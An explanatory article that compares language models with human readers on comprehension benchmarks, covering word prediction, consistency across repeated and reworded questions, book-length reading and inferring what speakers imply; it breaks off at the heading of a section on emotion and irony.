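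Oh and Linzen give two reasons why models can predict some words better than people can: long-term memory and short-term memory. A model is likely to predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers never learned this or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also keep access to the earlier wording of a text, so a model could easily predict the names that recur in a nineteenth-century Russian novel with a large cast. In experiments with repeated passages, models predicted the second occurrence almost perfectly, but people did not.

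The evidence on long-term memory is partly indirect. Models trained on less text match human reading times better, but training on less text changes many things about a model besides how many facts it has memorised.

*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* describes a game in which 60 people guessed the next token of texts from the internet and saw the right answer after each guess. They were right 29% of the time over 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 49% of the time. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%, so a few hours of practice apparently didn't help much.

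This doesn't mean that GPT-3 understood the texts better. A much smaller model, with 125 million parameters, beat every player except one who had made only 70 guesses. Models that good at prediction existed before GPT-2, yet people could write more coherent text than GPT-2. Predicting words well requires knowing many small facts about style and phrasing that a reader can safely ignore. A player who expects "large" when the author wrote "big" gets no credit, though the difference hardly affects the meaning.

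Better prediction also doesn't prevent misreading. Oh and Linzen note that model probabilities suggest only mild difficulty with garden-path sentences, possibly because a model can track several structures at once. But Amouyal and colleagues marked 22% of o1-preview's answers wrong. Some of those answers may have been reasonable inferences about hunters and deer rather than misreadings.

### Which readers to compare with

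The people in these experiments were mostly recruited through online research platforms, where people sign up to read instructions and answer questions for money, so they probably read better than the average adult. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 for its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills. On average across OECD countries, 26% of adults scored at Level 1 or below in literacy. At Level 1, people can find clearly marked information in a short text or list. Below it, they can at most understand short, simple sentences. Only 12% reached Level 4 or 5, which require people to understand long, dense texts and infer meanings that are not stated directly.

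In an easy sample question from the survey programme, the reader gets a list of preschool rules and has to find the latest time that children should arrive. The average adult can do more than this. The mean literacy score was 260, in Level 2, where people can cope with some distracting information in longer texts and make simple inferences from neighbouring sentences. Many LSAT reading questions would probably be difficult for someone at that level, but nobody in these studies gave the same test to the models and a representative sample of adults.

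Some of the survey's participants were also reading in a second language. It makes sense to include them in a baseline for the whole population, but their inclusion makes the survey a poor guide to how well fluent speakers understand one another's messages.

After choosing whom to test, a researcher has to decide how to combine their answers. The simplest baseline is the average individual's score, which suits someone deciding whether to ask a model or a random colleague what a letter means. A group's majority vote is usually more accurate because the others outvote a person who makes an occasional mistake. If five people each have an 85% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. A model that scores 90% would therefore do better than the average individual but worse than the majority vote.

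Majority voting lowers human scores when most people share the same misreading. If only 20% of people give the official answer, as with the reordered sentence about the deer, a majority of five will give it about 6% of the time. Depending on the question, either the crowd or the answer key may be wrong.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, found many cases where a test's official answer was doubtful. In their study, 117 people responded to questions from nine AI tests, on subjects including social situations, morality and humour, and agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether comments were supportive, agreement was 45%, which is below chance. People gave the comment "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" an average supportiveness rating of 69 out of 100, but the official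 answer was "unsupportive". To get a perfect score on that test, a model would have to disagree with most people about what counts as support.

Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance (scoring as well as people) from human-like performance (giving a similar spread of answers and making similar mistakes). A model that is never misled by a garden-path sentence could read better than people and still be a poor simulation of how people read. Human-level performance is the relevant standard for judging who reads more accurately, as long as the answer key is correct.

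The most demanding baseline is a careful expert who has the text, plenty of time and a clear explanation of the scoring. An expert who knew to treat anything unstated as false should get all the kissing questions right, as 51 of the original participants did without being experts. A model can at best tie with readers like that. To show that it was better, researchers would need questions that careful experts sometimes get wrong but whose answers can still be verified afterwards. They could find many such questions in a contract of several hundred pages but few in a two-sentence text.

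## How reliable model reading is over long texts and repeated questions

Someone who relies on a reader for a whole document usually needs every answer to be right, so an average score can be misleading. If a reader answers 97% of questions correctly and the errors are independent, the chance of getting eight questions in a row right is 78% (0.97^8 ≈ 0.78), and with 23 questions it falls below half. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) makes the same point about tasks with many steps, where a small error rate at each step adds up.

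For eight questions, 78% is close to the lowest possible share of perfect sets. If no two errors fell in the same set, 8 × 3% = 24% of sets would contain an error and 76% would be perfect. If errors always came together, so that a reader who missed one question missed all eight, 97% of sets would be perfect.

### Why errors cluster

Real errors are not independent, partly because some questions are much harder than others for a given reader. A reader who always gets 94 out of 100 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other six also averages 97%. If someone picks one of the 100 questions at random and asks it eight times, all eight answers will be right about 94% of the time, because the reader never misses most of the questions. If someone picks eight different questions at random, the chance that all eight answers will be right is still about 78%. Clustered errors therefore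 make a perfect run more likely when one question is repeated, but not when a document raises many different questions.

Errors on different questions can also have a common cause. Someone who misreads which company a contract means by "the Supplier" will get every question about the supplier's duties wrong. At the same overall error rate, mistakes like this leave more documents with no errors, but the documents with errors have more of them.

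### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To get credit for a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

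The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but on average they got credit for only 85.8% of question families. According to Faisal, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got credit for 73.7% of families, and the weakest model for 18.6%.

These results also show how strongly errors cluster. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, it would have got credit for about 70% of families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). The five best models solved every family at least once in four attempts, so they were evidently able to answer the questions they missed, but didn't do so every time.

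Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong, so the 85.8% is presumably lower than models would score on a random sample of easy questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if the failure seemed absurd for such a capable system.

The test measures visual perception as well as reading. Rojas reports that 316 of the questions include an image and 228 are text only. Visual mistakes, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers.

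By these figures, text-only questions make up 42% of the exam but account for at most about 27% of the wrong answers. If that split also holds for a model that is wrong 3% of the time overall, its error rate is at most about 1.9% on text-only questions and at least 3.8% on questions with an image. At a 1.9% error rate, the model would answer all of eight independent text-only questions correctly about 86% of the time. Some of those errors have little to do with comprehension, since at least 21 of the 57 text-only families involve manipulating symbols by rule or following awkward formatting instructions.

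People also made mistakes on these questions. At least three out of four human raters got each original question right, but Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models were therefore more accurate on a single attempt than the average rater, even on questions selected because other models had failed them. The comparison is inexact because the models' scores also include the variations. It also doesn't show how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

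### What happens when the wording changes

A model's average score can hide how much its answers depend on wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) proposes asking each question in several equivalent ways, then sorting the questions into three groups. A model's knowledge is reliable if it answers every version correctly, brittle if only some, and absent if none. A single correct answer can't show whether the knowledge is reliable or brittle.

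It is hard to be sure that two wordings of a question are equivalent. The same study used language models to check this, and human annotators agreed with them on 97% to 98% of pairs. Some apparent inconsistency in tests like this may therefore come from rewordings that slightly changed the question.

A model can also give stable answers that are wrong. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something and then judge their own output. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the new question. A model could answer the original question, rewrite it successfully, and still fail to choose that answer.

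Models with higher self-consistency, meaning they agreed with themselves more often, also tended to repeat more of the medical mistakes that doctors had identified. This correlation comes from ten models in one field, so it is weak evidence that self-consistency causes mistakes, but it is a good reason not to treat agreement as proof that an answer is correct. Asking a model the same question twice can catch an occasional slip, but not a misreading that the model makes every time.

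Small changes in wording mislead people too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. Among people, 79% correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1% did when the researchers replaced "coffee" with "stew".

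As with the kissing questions, some of those answers may have been reasonable inferences, because the sentence about the stove has no obvious purpose unless Ali is about to heat the stew. People don't usually heat coffee that way, so readers of the coffee version had less reason to make the same inference. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their scenarios are somewhat ambiguous.

Other errors are harder to excuse. If a painting or a distant city is north of Ali, it is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. People got only 58% of such questions right when the object was nearby, like the painting, and 64% when it was distant, like the city.

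Across all the scenarios, people averaged 71%, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. A small Google model, gemma-4-12b, got 61%, so only the stronger models outperformed people. When Studdiford and Lupyan repeated questions to a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again, and some defended their wrong answers.

### What long texts add

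A reader of a long text has to find evidence in different places, track what has changed, and combine the pieces. Suppose a contract sets a notice period of 30 days on page 4, an amendment on page 90 raises it to 60, and a schedule at the end exempts customers who signed before a certain date. To tell a customer how much notice to give, a reader has to find all three passages, see that the second replaces the first, and check when the customer signed. Each passage might be easy to understand by itself, but a reader who stops at page 4 could give a confident but wrong answer.

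Novels make similar demands, because characters lie, change their minds and turn out to be someone else. NoCha, an influential test from 2024, gave models pairs of claims about a novel, one true and one false. Scoring the claims in pairs guards against response bias, the tendency to favour one answer whatever the evidence. A model that calls every claim true is right about half of the claims but never gets both claims in a pair right. Random guessing gets both right a quarter of the time.

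In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 with 1,124 questions about 103 novels. The English novels averaged more than 250,000 tokens and the Chinese ones more than 320,000. A language model wrote the questions using plot summaries from Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. The tested models couldn't see these summaries.

Many of these novels were probably in the models' training data, so Du and colleagues first tested four strong models on the questions without the books. They dropped every question that any of the four answered correctly, which accounts for most of the fall from 11,584 questions to 1,124. On the remaining questions, no model scored above 11.7% without the books, so a high score required having the text. The filter probably also made the test harder than the questions people normally ask about novels, because it removed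 those a well-informed model could answer from memory or by guessing.

Each model tried the questions in three ways:

- **Whole book:** The model received the full text of the novel.
- **Single search:** A program found the three passages of 512 tokens that best matched the question, and the model saw only those.
- **Repeated search:** The model could run up to eight searches before answering.

For a novel of 250,000 tokens, a single search gives the model about 0.6% of the text. That may be enough to find one fact, but it is poorly suited to following a character through a plot. When books were short enough for the model to read whole, giving it the full text raised scores by an average of 10.9 percentage points over a single search and 4.4 points over repeated searches.

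The best score with repeated searches was 64.8%. GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which can take in about a million tokens, scored higher when given the whole book. Du and colleagues concluded that most of the models still struggled with very long texts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the exception. Some of the failures were due to lack of space, because they counted a question as failed if the book didn't fit. One model with room for only 32,000 tokens scored zero with whole books but 50.4% with repeated searches.

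A perfect score may also have been impossible, since five of the 100 questions that Du and colleagues checked by hand were not fully correct. These results show that book-length reading was far from solved for the models of 2025. They don't show whether people would have done better, because they only compare models with one another. Newer models have since replaced all 12.

*LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could spot false statements in summaries of works of fiction between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long, and found that they still did this poorly. But the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the result applies to fairly small, downloadable models and is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

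### What a collection of comments says overall

Some questions, such as what viewers thought of a film, can't be answered from any single passage. The reader has to judge the balance of opinion across many comments. *Beyond Facts* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) introduces Text2DistBench, a test of this skill. Its 540 questions are about YouTube comments on 20 films and songs released between July and October 2025, with 50 comments for each.

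Several language models labelled each comment as positive or negative and by topic, such as acting or storyline, and the majority label became the official one. People who checked the labels agreed with 95% of them. Guo and colleagues left out comments that had no majority label or covered several topics, so the test omits some of the most ambiguous opinions.

Some questions require the model to name the most common or second most common category. Others require it to estimate percentages, and the score depends on how far the estimate is from the truth:

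score = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the estimated and true shares)

Suppose 50% of comments are about acting, 30% about the storyline, 10% about the visuals and 10% about the sound. A model that estimates 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% is off by 10 percentage points on two topics. The differences add up to 0.2, so the score is 0.9.

GPT-5.1 did best on estimates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at naming the second most common category. All six models did much better than chance. They were best at overall shares, such as the proportion of positive comments, worse when they had to look within one group, such as comments about the acting, and worst when they had to consider topic and attitude together. This is probably partly because the groups are smaller. In a set of 50 comments, misjudging one changes the overall share by two percentage points. If only eight are about the acting, misjudging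 one of them changes the share within that group by 12.5 points.

Guo and colleagues also found that models could often estimate the balance of opinion fairly closely from basic facts about a film or song, without the comments. A good estimate therefore doesn't prove that the model read the comments well. This matters most when opinion is unusual, because that is when the comments are most needed. For example, if viewers disliked a film that looked like a certain success, a model that relied on the basic facts would misjudge their opinion.

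### How people fail on long texts

People get tired, skip paragraphs that look routine, and forget by page 200 a definition they read on page 4. Rereading helps only if they realise they have missed something. A model doesn't get tired and can process a tenth contract the same way as the first.

The value of this is hard to judge because most of the available human scores come from short texts. The adults in Shultz and colleagues' comparison heard stories of about 200 words, and the people tested in the dispute over who kissed whom read a sentence or two at a time. Their scores are weak evidence of how well people understand a contract in their third hour of reading it. The OECD's survey gives some indication, since only 12% of adults reached the levels that require understanding long, dense texts.

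Models have some similar failures. The models that Kuo and colleagues tested made more mistakes when they received all 55 questions at once. A system that searches a document instead of reading all of it also skips most of the text, and its user may not know this, whereas people tend to know when they have only skimmed something.

### Where models are the more reliable readers

The claim that models read more reliably than people is strongest for typed texts of up to a few pages that contain the information needed to answer. The best current models make few errors on such texts, and the average person makes several times as many on some of the same kinds of question. Researchers have rarely measured how consistently people answer, but to match these models, people would need to be much more consistent than their single-try scores suggest. The claim doesn't extend to every model, as gemma-4-12b's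 61% illustrates.

A strong model that reads the whole of a long report or contract is probably more reliable than a person who skims it. There is no good evidence that it is more reliable than a careful person with enough time, and the results on novels are a reason for caution. It is safest to have the model cite the passages behind its answer so that a person can check them. This works well for catching a clause the model misread, but less well for catching an exception it missed.

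Screenshots and scanned pages add a source of error, because the model has to interpret an image as well as the text. Many messaging apps show who sent each message by placing it on one side of the screen. Position was one of the main things models misjudged in Humanity's First Exam, so a model could read every word of a screenshot correctly and still attribute a message to the wrong person. Pasting the conversation as text, with the senders' names, avoids that risk.

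## Inferring what a speaker implied

A reader can know every word of a conversation, and who wrote each message, without working out what the writers meant. Grice explained how a listener infers "no" from "I wore gloves", but not how confident the listener should be. The Rational Speech Act model, which grew out of a 2012 paper by the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, treats this reasoning as a probability calculation.

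### The Rational Speech Act model

The model describes a listener who considers what the speaker could have said instead. Suppose Ann says "Some of the guests left." Her words are literally true even if all of them left. But in that case she could have said "All of the guests left", which would have been more informative, so her choice of "some" is evidence that some guests stayed.

*On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a three-step version of the calculation. We can apply it to Ann if we assume that she knows how many guests left, that she can say only "some" or "all", and that before she speaks the listener thinks "some but not all" and "all" are equally likely.

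The calculation starts with a literal listener, who rules out any situation in which the words would be false and otherwise keeps the same beliefs as before:

L0(situation | words) ∝ truth(words, situation) × P(situation)

P is the probability of the situation before Ann speaks, truth is 1 if the words are true in that situation and 0 if they are false, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The literal listener would be certain that everyone left after hearing "all". Hearing "some" rules nothing out, so the listener's belief in "not all" stays at 0.50.

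The next step is a speaker who tends to choose words that would lead the literal listener to the truth:

S1(words | situation) = L0(situation | words) / (sum of L0 for all the words she could use)

If only some guests left, "all" would be false, so Ann is certain to say "some". If everyone left, the true situation would have a probability of 0.5 given "some" and 1 given "all". She therefore says "some" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3 and "all" with probability 2/3.

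Finally, a pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from Ann's words to the situation:

L1(not all | "some") = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.5) = 0.75

Hearing "some" has raised the listener's belief in "not all" from 0.50 to 0.75.

The exact figure depends on how strongly Ann prefers informative words. The full model represents this preference with α, the power to which each L0 value is raised in the speaker's step. The example uses α = 1. With α = 2, Ann would say "some" only one time in five if everyone had left, and the listener's belief in "not all" would rise to 0.83. The figure also depends on the listener's prior beliefs. With α = 1, a listener who was already 90% sure that everyone had left would raise their belief in "not all" only from 0.10 to 0.19.

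The remaining 0.25 in the original example leaves room for Ann to cancel the implicature by adding "in fact, they all did".

The calculation is easy because Ann had only two options. Nobody can list everything a suspect might have said instead of "I wore gloves", so the theory has been hard to apply to ordinary conversation. Most tests of language models only check whether a model picks the meaning that people would, and don't involve such a calculation.

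### From near chance to human averages

Ruis and colleagues tested models on 600 exchanges in which the reply to a question implied yes or no. When Juan answered a question with "I have to work", for example, most of the models had to give "which means no" a higher probability than "which means yes" to be correct. Twenty people judged the same exchanges, with five people judging each one. They averaged 86.2% correct, and the best of them scored 92%.

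Models trained only to predict text scored between 51% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models also trained to follow varied instructions did better. Four OpenAI models of this kind scored between 70% and 73%. Ruis and colleagues added GPT-4 in a 2023 revision of their 2022 paper, and it scored 82%. When they gave it five worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, its score rose to 86.5%, level with the average person.

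One of the exchanges that models kept getting wrong was "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" followed by "You can't rely on it". The reply implies that there is a bus. Even with five examples, GPT-4 got this wrong with all six wordings of the task, but when it reasoned step by step, it was right with five of the six.

People and most models did worse on some kinds of implicature than others. A listener needs almost no context to understand the reply "Some" to the question "You know all these people?" Understanding "I've gotta get up early" as a refusal of a nightcap takes knowledge about drinking and sleep, and scores were often lower on exchanges like this. Some human errors were on exchanges that had more than one reasonable reading or a wrong answer in the key.

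*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) compared models with 374 people on seven kinds of task, including indirect requests, white lies, metaphors and jokes. The largest models came near the human scores on some tasks but did worst on humour, irony and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims. In one example of such a remark, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." The correct answer is that Jane doesn't want to discuss it.

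The wrong answers in this test included a literal reading and several that only shared words or associations with the story. When the best models made a mistake, they usually chose the literal reading, as people did. This suggests that the models processed the literal meaning but failed to infer what the speaker implied.

Hu and colleagues also tested the models and 30 new participants on the remark and question alone, without the story. Scores fell most on irony and much less on indirect requests and metaphors, presumably because a remark such as "I am getting cold" is a familiar way of asking for something. When they shuffled the words of the stories in another experiment, the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, so these models may have been relying partly on vocabulary and not on who did what. People did not take the shuffled version, so it is unclear how much this should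 count against the models.

By late 2023, GPT-4 did as well as people on longer dialogues. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024) used 200 dialogues from the Chinese sitcom *My Own Swordsman*, with four written interpretations of one line in each. In one dialogue, Wei complains about nagging parents and lets slip that she sneaked out of the house. When her friend notices, Wei claims she meant that she skated out, because the Chinese words for "sneak" and "skate" share a character. The reader has to recognise that she is covering up a slip of the tongue.

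GPT-4 chose the right interpretation 94.0% of the time. Ten undergraduates at a Chinese university averaged 93.1% on a sample of 32 questions, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.80). With samples of this size, either side could really be a few percentage points ahead. The other models scored much lower, with the second best at 78.5% and GPT-3.5 at 55%, so GPT-4's result does not apply to language models in general. Bojić and colleagues (2025) went further and reported that GPT-4 outscored people.

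### Interpreting clues on a scale

Multiple-choice tests let a reader eliminate implausible answers. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by using the party game Wavelength. One player sees a number from 0 to 100, which marks a position on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a clue. The other player guesses the number. For a target of 70, one clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.3.

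Unusually for a test of speaker's meaning, the correct answer in the game is the number the speaker was trying to communicate, so the researchers don't have to rely on other readers' opinions of what the speaker meant.

The study recruited 708 people in the United States and collected 40 guesses for each of 100 clues. People's average guess missed the target by 9.0 points. Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B missed by 8.5, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B missed by 9.9. Smaller models did noticeably worse.

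The comparison was probably harder for the models to do well in than it looks. Averaging 40 people's guesses cancels out many individual errors, so a model that matches the average is likely to be more accurate than a typical player. The researchers had also started with about six clues for each target and chosen those that people interpreted most accurately.

People's guesses varied more than the models' did. So someone who asks a model how a message will come across may get a confident answer and not realize that human readers would disagree with each other about it.

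Qiu and colleagues also added the Rational Speech Act calculation to the models, which generated the list of alternative clues themselves. This did not make the models' guesses clearly more accurate, possibly because they were already doing something similar. Their written reasoning often compared the clue with others the speaker might have given.

The calculation was more useful when models had to give the clues. Qwen3 32B produced 32 candidate clues, and the calculation favoured those that would lead a literal listener to the right number. This reduced the average error of human guessers from 15.5 points to 11.9. With clues written by people, the error was 9.0, although these were again the best of about six. On a scale from short to long with a target of 60, the model's original clue was "jeans", and people guessed 84, perhaps because jeans are long compared with other clothes. The human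 clue was "Hollywood movie", and the average guess was 59.

### Reading hostility into questions

Most everyday remarks don't refer to a position on a scale, and the same words can be a request, an offer or an insult. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests this by keeping a question the same and changing the situation. In one item, a timid house guest asks a host sitting beside an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The reader chooses among five meanings, including "You should put on a jacket", "I'm offering to turn on the heater" and "Please close the window". Each could be correct in some situation, but here the guest wants the window closed.

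On 400 hard items, human annotators averaged 89%. The 12 models scored between 45% and 67%, and most were around 60%. OpenAI's o3 did best. GPT-4o's score is 62% in the results but 76% in the paper's introduction.

One recurring error was to attribute hostile intentions to the speaker. In one scenario, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries, and an older sibling confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" Annotators understood this as a friendly offer. A model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself," apparently because it took "confidently" as a sign of contempt.

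Models also overinterpreted details that were not hostile. In another scenario, a parent ignores a child's request for louder music, then asks, with a sheepish expression, for the volume to be turned down. Annotators thought the parent only wanted less noise. A model answered that the parent was apologising for not considering the child's love of music. That reading is possible, but it requires assuming a lot about one facial expression.

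Arai and Ren told models to be generous about the speaker's intentions and not to assume malice without evidence. This helped two small models but had little effect on larger ones. The study gives examples of the hostile readings but doesn't count them, so it is unclear how much of the gap they explain.

The error could still do harm. Someone who asks a model what a colleague's short message meant may already suspect that the colleague is annoyed. If the model confirms that suspicion too readily, the two could end up arguing over a friendly message.

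The gap of more than 20 percentage points between people and the best model comes partly from how the researchers built the test. They recruited 62 annotators, had five judge each item, and kept only items where at least four chose the same answer, which became the key. Those annotators' average agreement with the key therefore had to be at least 80%, however hard the items were. The 400 hard items were also ones where models and annotators tended to disagree, or where annotators had rejected the meaning originally intended. On all 819 items that passed the agreement check, GPT-4o scored 82%.

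GPT-4o had also written the scenarios. When annotators rejected the intended meaning, their interpretation became the official answer. This makes sense for scenes written by a model, which may be unconvincing, but most readers of a real message can be wrong about what the sender meant.

### Invented dialogues and real phone calls

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' test, ImplicatureX, includes 144 short invented dialogues and 50 excerpts from recordings of real phone conversations. Researchers usually write invented dialogues to make the implied meaning clear, but people on the phone aren't speaking for an outside reader. The test also has 77 items based on newspaper articles and on uses of "some" to suggest "not all". The best models did about as well as people on those 77 items.

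Ninety people rated how likely each implied belief was, from 1 to 7, with five people rating each item. On invented dialogues, people recognised 91% of the implicatures, and the best model, a version of GPT-5.4 that reasons before answering, recognised 81%. On phone conversations, people recognised 78%, and Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the largest models in each family, recognised 60%.

A much smaller model, the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, did better than that. It scored 78% on the phone conversations, level with people, while the eight-billion-parameter version scored 42%. Response bias is a more plausible explanation for this gap than a real difference in understanding. The models had to say whether an interpretation was true or false, and "true" was always the right answer, so a model that tended to answer "true" would get a high score.

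Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues checked how much the models relied on the conversation by removing it and asking about the belief alone:

| Model | Invented dialogue | Same beliefs, no dialogue | Phone call | Same beliefs, no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 81% | 44% | 44% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 88% | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 59% | 91% | 78% | 58% |

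Llama 3.3 did slightly better without the conversations than with them, so its scores are weak evidence that it understood what the speakers implied. GPT-5.4 scored lower than Llama on the phone calls, but it did much better with the conversations than without them, so it was clearly using what the speakers said.

The phone conversations also contain some weak implicatures. In one, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", and the official interpretation is that the couple play golf near their home. This is a reasonable guess, but people can live near a golf course without playing golf, so a careful reader could call the interpretation false, or at least unproven.

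The wording of the task makes this problem worse. Juan's "I have to work" suggests that he isn't coming to the party, but that doesn't make it true. The models had to decide whether an "interpretation" of the speaker's words was "true or false", which could mean either whether the speaker implied it or whether it was a fact. A model that answered the second question might reject an implicature it had correctly inferred.

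The standard for people was more lenient. Their answers counted as correct if the average rating for an item, adjusted for how each person used the scale, was above that person's usual level. Half of the test items each person saw included a cancellation, which lowered that level. Someone whose ratings averaged 3.8 could rate an implicature 4, the middle of the scale, and this would count towards recognising it. The human scores are also group averages, not individual scores.

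The test also measured cancellation, where a speaker adds something that makes an earlier implication less likely. The speaker near the golf course continues, "Unfortunately the house is taking up time", which makes it less likely that the couple play golf. People lowered their ratings for 92% of the phone conversations when they saw the cancellation. The largest Qwen 3 model with reasoning did so for 84%, but GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so for only 36%.

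Much of GPT-5.4's very low score may come from the method. The researchers estimated its probabilities by asking each question ten times. If it answered "false" all ten times before the cancellation, the estimate was already zero and could not fall, so the item counted as a failure. Even when the speaker explicitly denied the implied belief, GPT-5.4 got credit only half the time. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble with negation, but a model this capable probably understands a plain denial.

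A fairer comparison counts only the implicatures that each side recognised. Here, GPT-5.4 responded correctly to 17 of 22 cancellations in the phone conversations (77%), and people to 36 of 39 (92%). On invented dialogues, GPT-5.4 scored 95% and people 99%. People still did better, but most of GPT-5.4's difficulty was with accepting the original implicature.

### When "if" means "only if"

A reader can also misunderstand a speaker by being too logical. If Mary says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", most people assume that Paul won't get the money unless he mows the lawn, although she hasn't strictly said what will happen if he doesn't. But if she says "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", people don't normally infer that there is no pizza if John isn't hungry. Linguists call the second kind of sentence a biscuit conditional, after a well-known example about biscuits on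 a sideboard.

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested both kinds in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. They gave 25 models and 313 native speakers the same texts and let them answer in their own words. In the important cases, the condition was false. For instance, the lawn had not been mowed, and the reader had to say whether, based on what Mary said, it was true that Paul got €50.

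People gave the expected "no" to questions like this more than 88% of the time but the expected "yes" about the pizza only 57% of the time, so even people often missed the intended meaning. Results differed little between languages for both people and models.

Few models distinguished between the two kinds of sentence as people did. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, mostly kept to strict logic. Eight others read "only if" into both kinds, which fits the sentence about the lawn but wrongly makes the pizza depend on whether John is hungry. Llama 3.3, for example, gave the expected answer 97% of the time for sentences like the lawn one and 17% for those like the pizza one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11% and 3%.

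The human answer is the better interpretation of what Mary meant, because people don't usually offer money for a job if they would pay it anyway. Still, the answer key seems a little harsh in counting "that doesn't follow" as wrong in the lawn example, since Paul might have earned €50 by washing the car. Someone checking a contract would want a reader to notice that possibility, and the phrase "based on what Mary says" could encourage the same caution.

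A strictly logical reading is harder to defend in the pizza example. Mary had no reason to mention the oven unless she believed there was pizza in it, and John's hunger matters only because it would make the information useful to him. A model that replies "not necessarily" fails to account for her reason for speaking, as did about four in ten human answers.

### Why the results conflict

Progress between generations of models explains some of the disagreement. On the exchanges between Esther and Juan, GPT-3 scored 58% and GPT-4 scored 82% without worked examples. But newer models did not always compare better with people. GPT-4 matched students on the sitcom in 2023, while GPT-5.4 was well behind people on phone calls in 2026. OpenAI's models probably did not become worse at understanding people over that time.

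Llama 3.3 70B took all four of the newer tests, so its results show how much depends on the test:

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength, average error | 8.5 points | 9.0 points |
| DRInQ, hard items | 58% | 89% |
| ImplicatureX, invented dialogues | 77% | 91% |
| ImplicatureX, phone conversations | 60% | 78% |
| Conditionals, "only if" reading | 97% | over 88% |
| Conditionals, biscuit reading | 17% | 57% |

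This model seems to understand speakers about as well as people do if judged only by the first test, but far less well if judged only by the second.

The difference is partly due to the source of the dialogue. Sitcom writers need the audience to get the joke, and researchers who write test items remove the ones that confuse people. In a real phone call, the speakers can leave much more unsaid because they only need to understand each other, and a transcript leaves out their tone of voice. Human scores fell from 91% on invented dialogues to 78% on phone calls, so either the real conversations were harder for people as well as models, or the interpretations scored as correct were less certain.

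The answer key matters at least as much. If the correct answer is whatever most people choose, a model can never show that it understands a speaker better than the majority does. Wavelength is the only one of these tests in which the speaker's intention determines the correct answer, and the best models matched people on it. That is suggestive, but guessing a number from a two-word clue is very different from interpreting a message from a friend. Models may also be better at judging how cold early winter is than at judging why someone mentioned the weather.

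The question format can favour either models or humans. Multiple-choice questions list the right interpretation, so a model only has to recognise it. If the question is whether a belief is true, a cautious model may reject a reasonable inference, and a model that answers yes to everything will seem to have made the inference. Asking models to explain in their own words what the speaker meant would avoid both problems, but people would then have to judge the explanations.

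A better test would use real messages whose senders wrote down what they meant at the time. Strangers and models would explain the same messages, and the senders would judge which explanations were right. Such a test could show that models were better than people, not just that they agreed with them. It should also include the latest models, since the newest one in these studies is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came later. They may well do better, because stronger models have usually improved on tests like the one with Esther and Juan. But the errors with the siblings and the pizza came from capable models and weren't caused by misunderstanding any of the words, so better reading alone might not fix them.

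## Reading emotion, irony and tone

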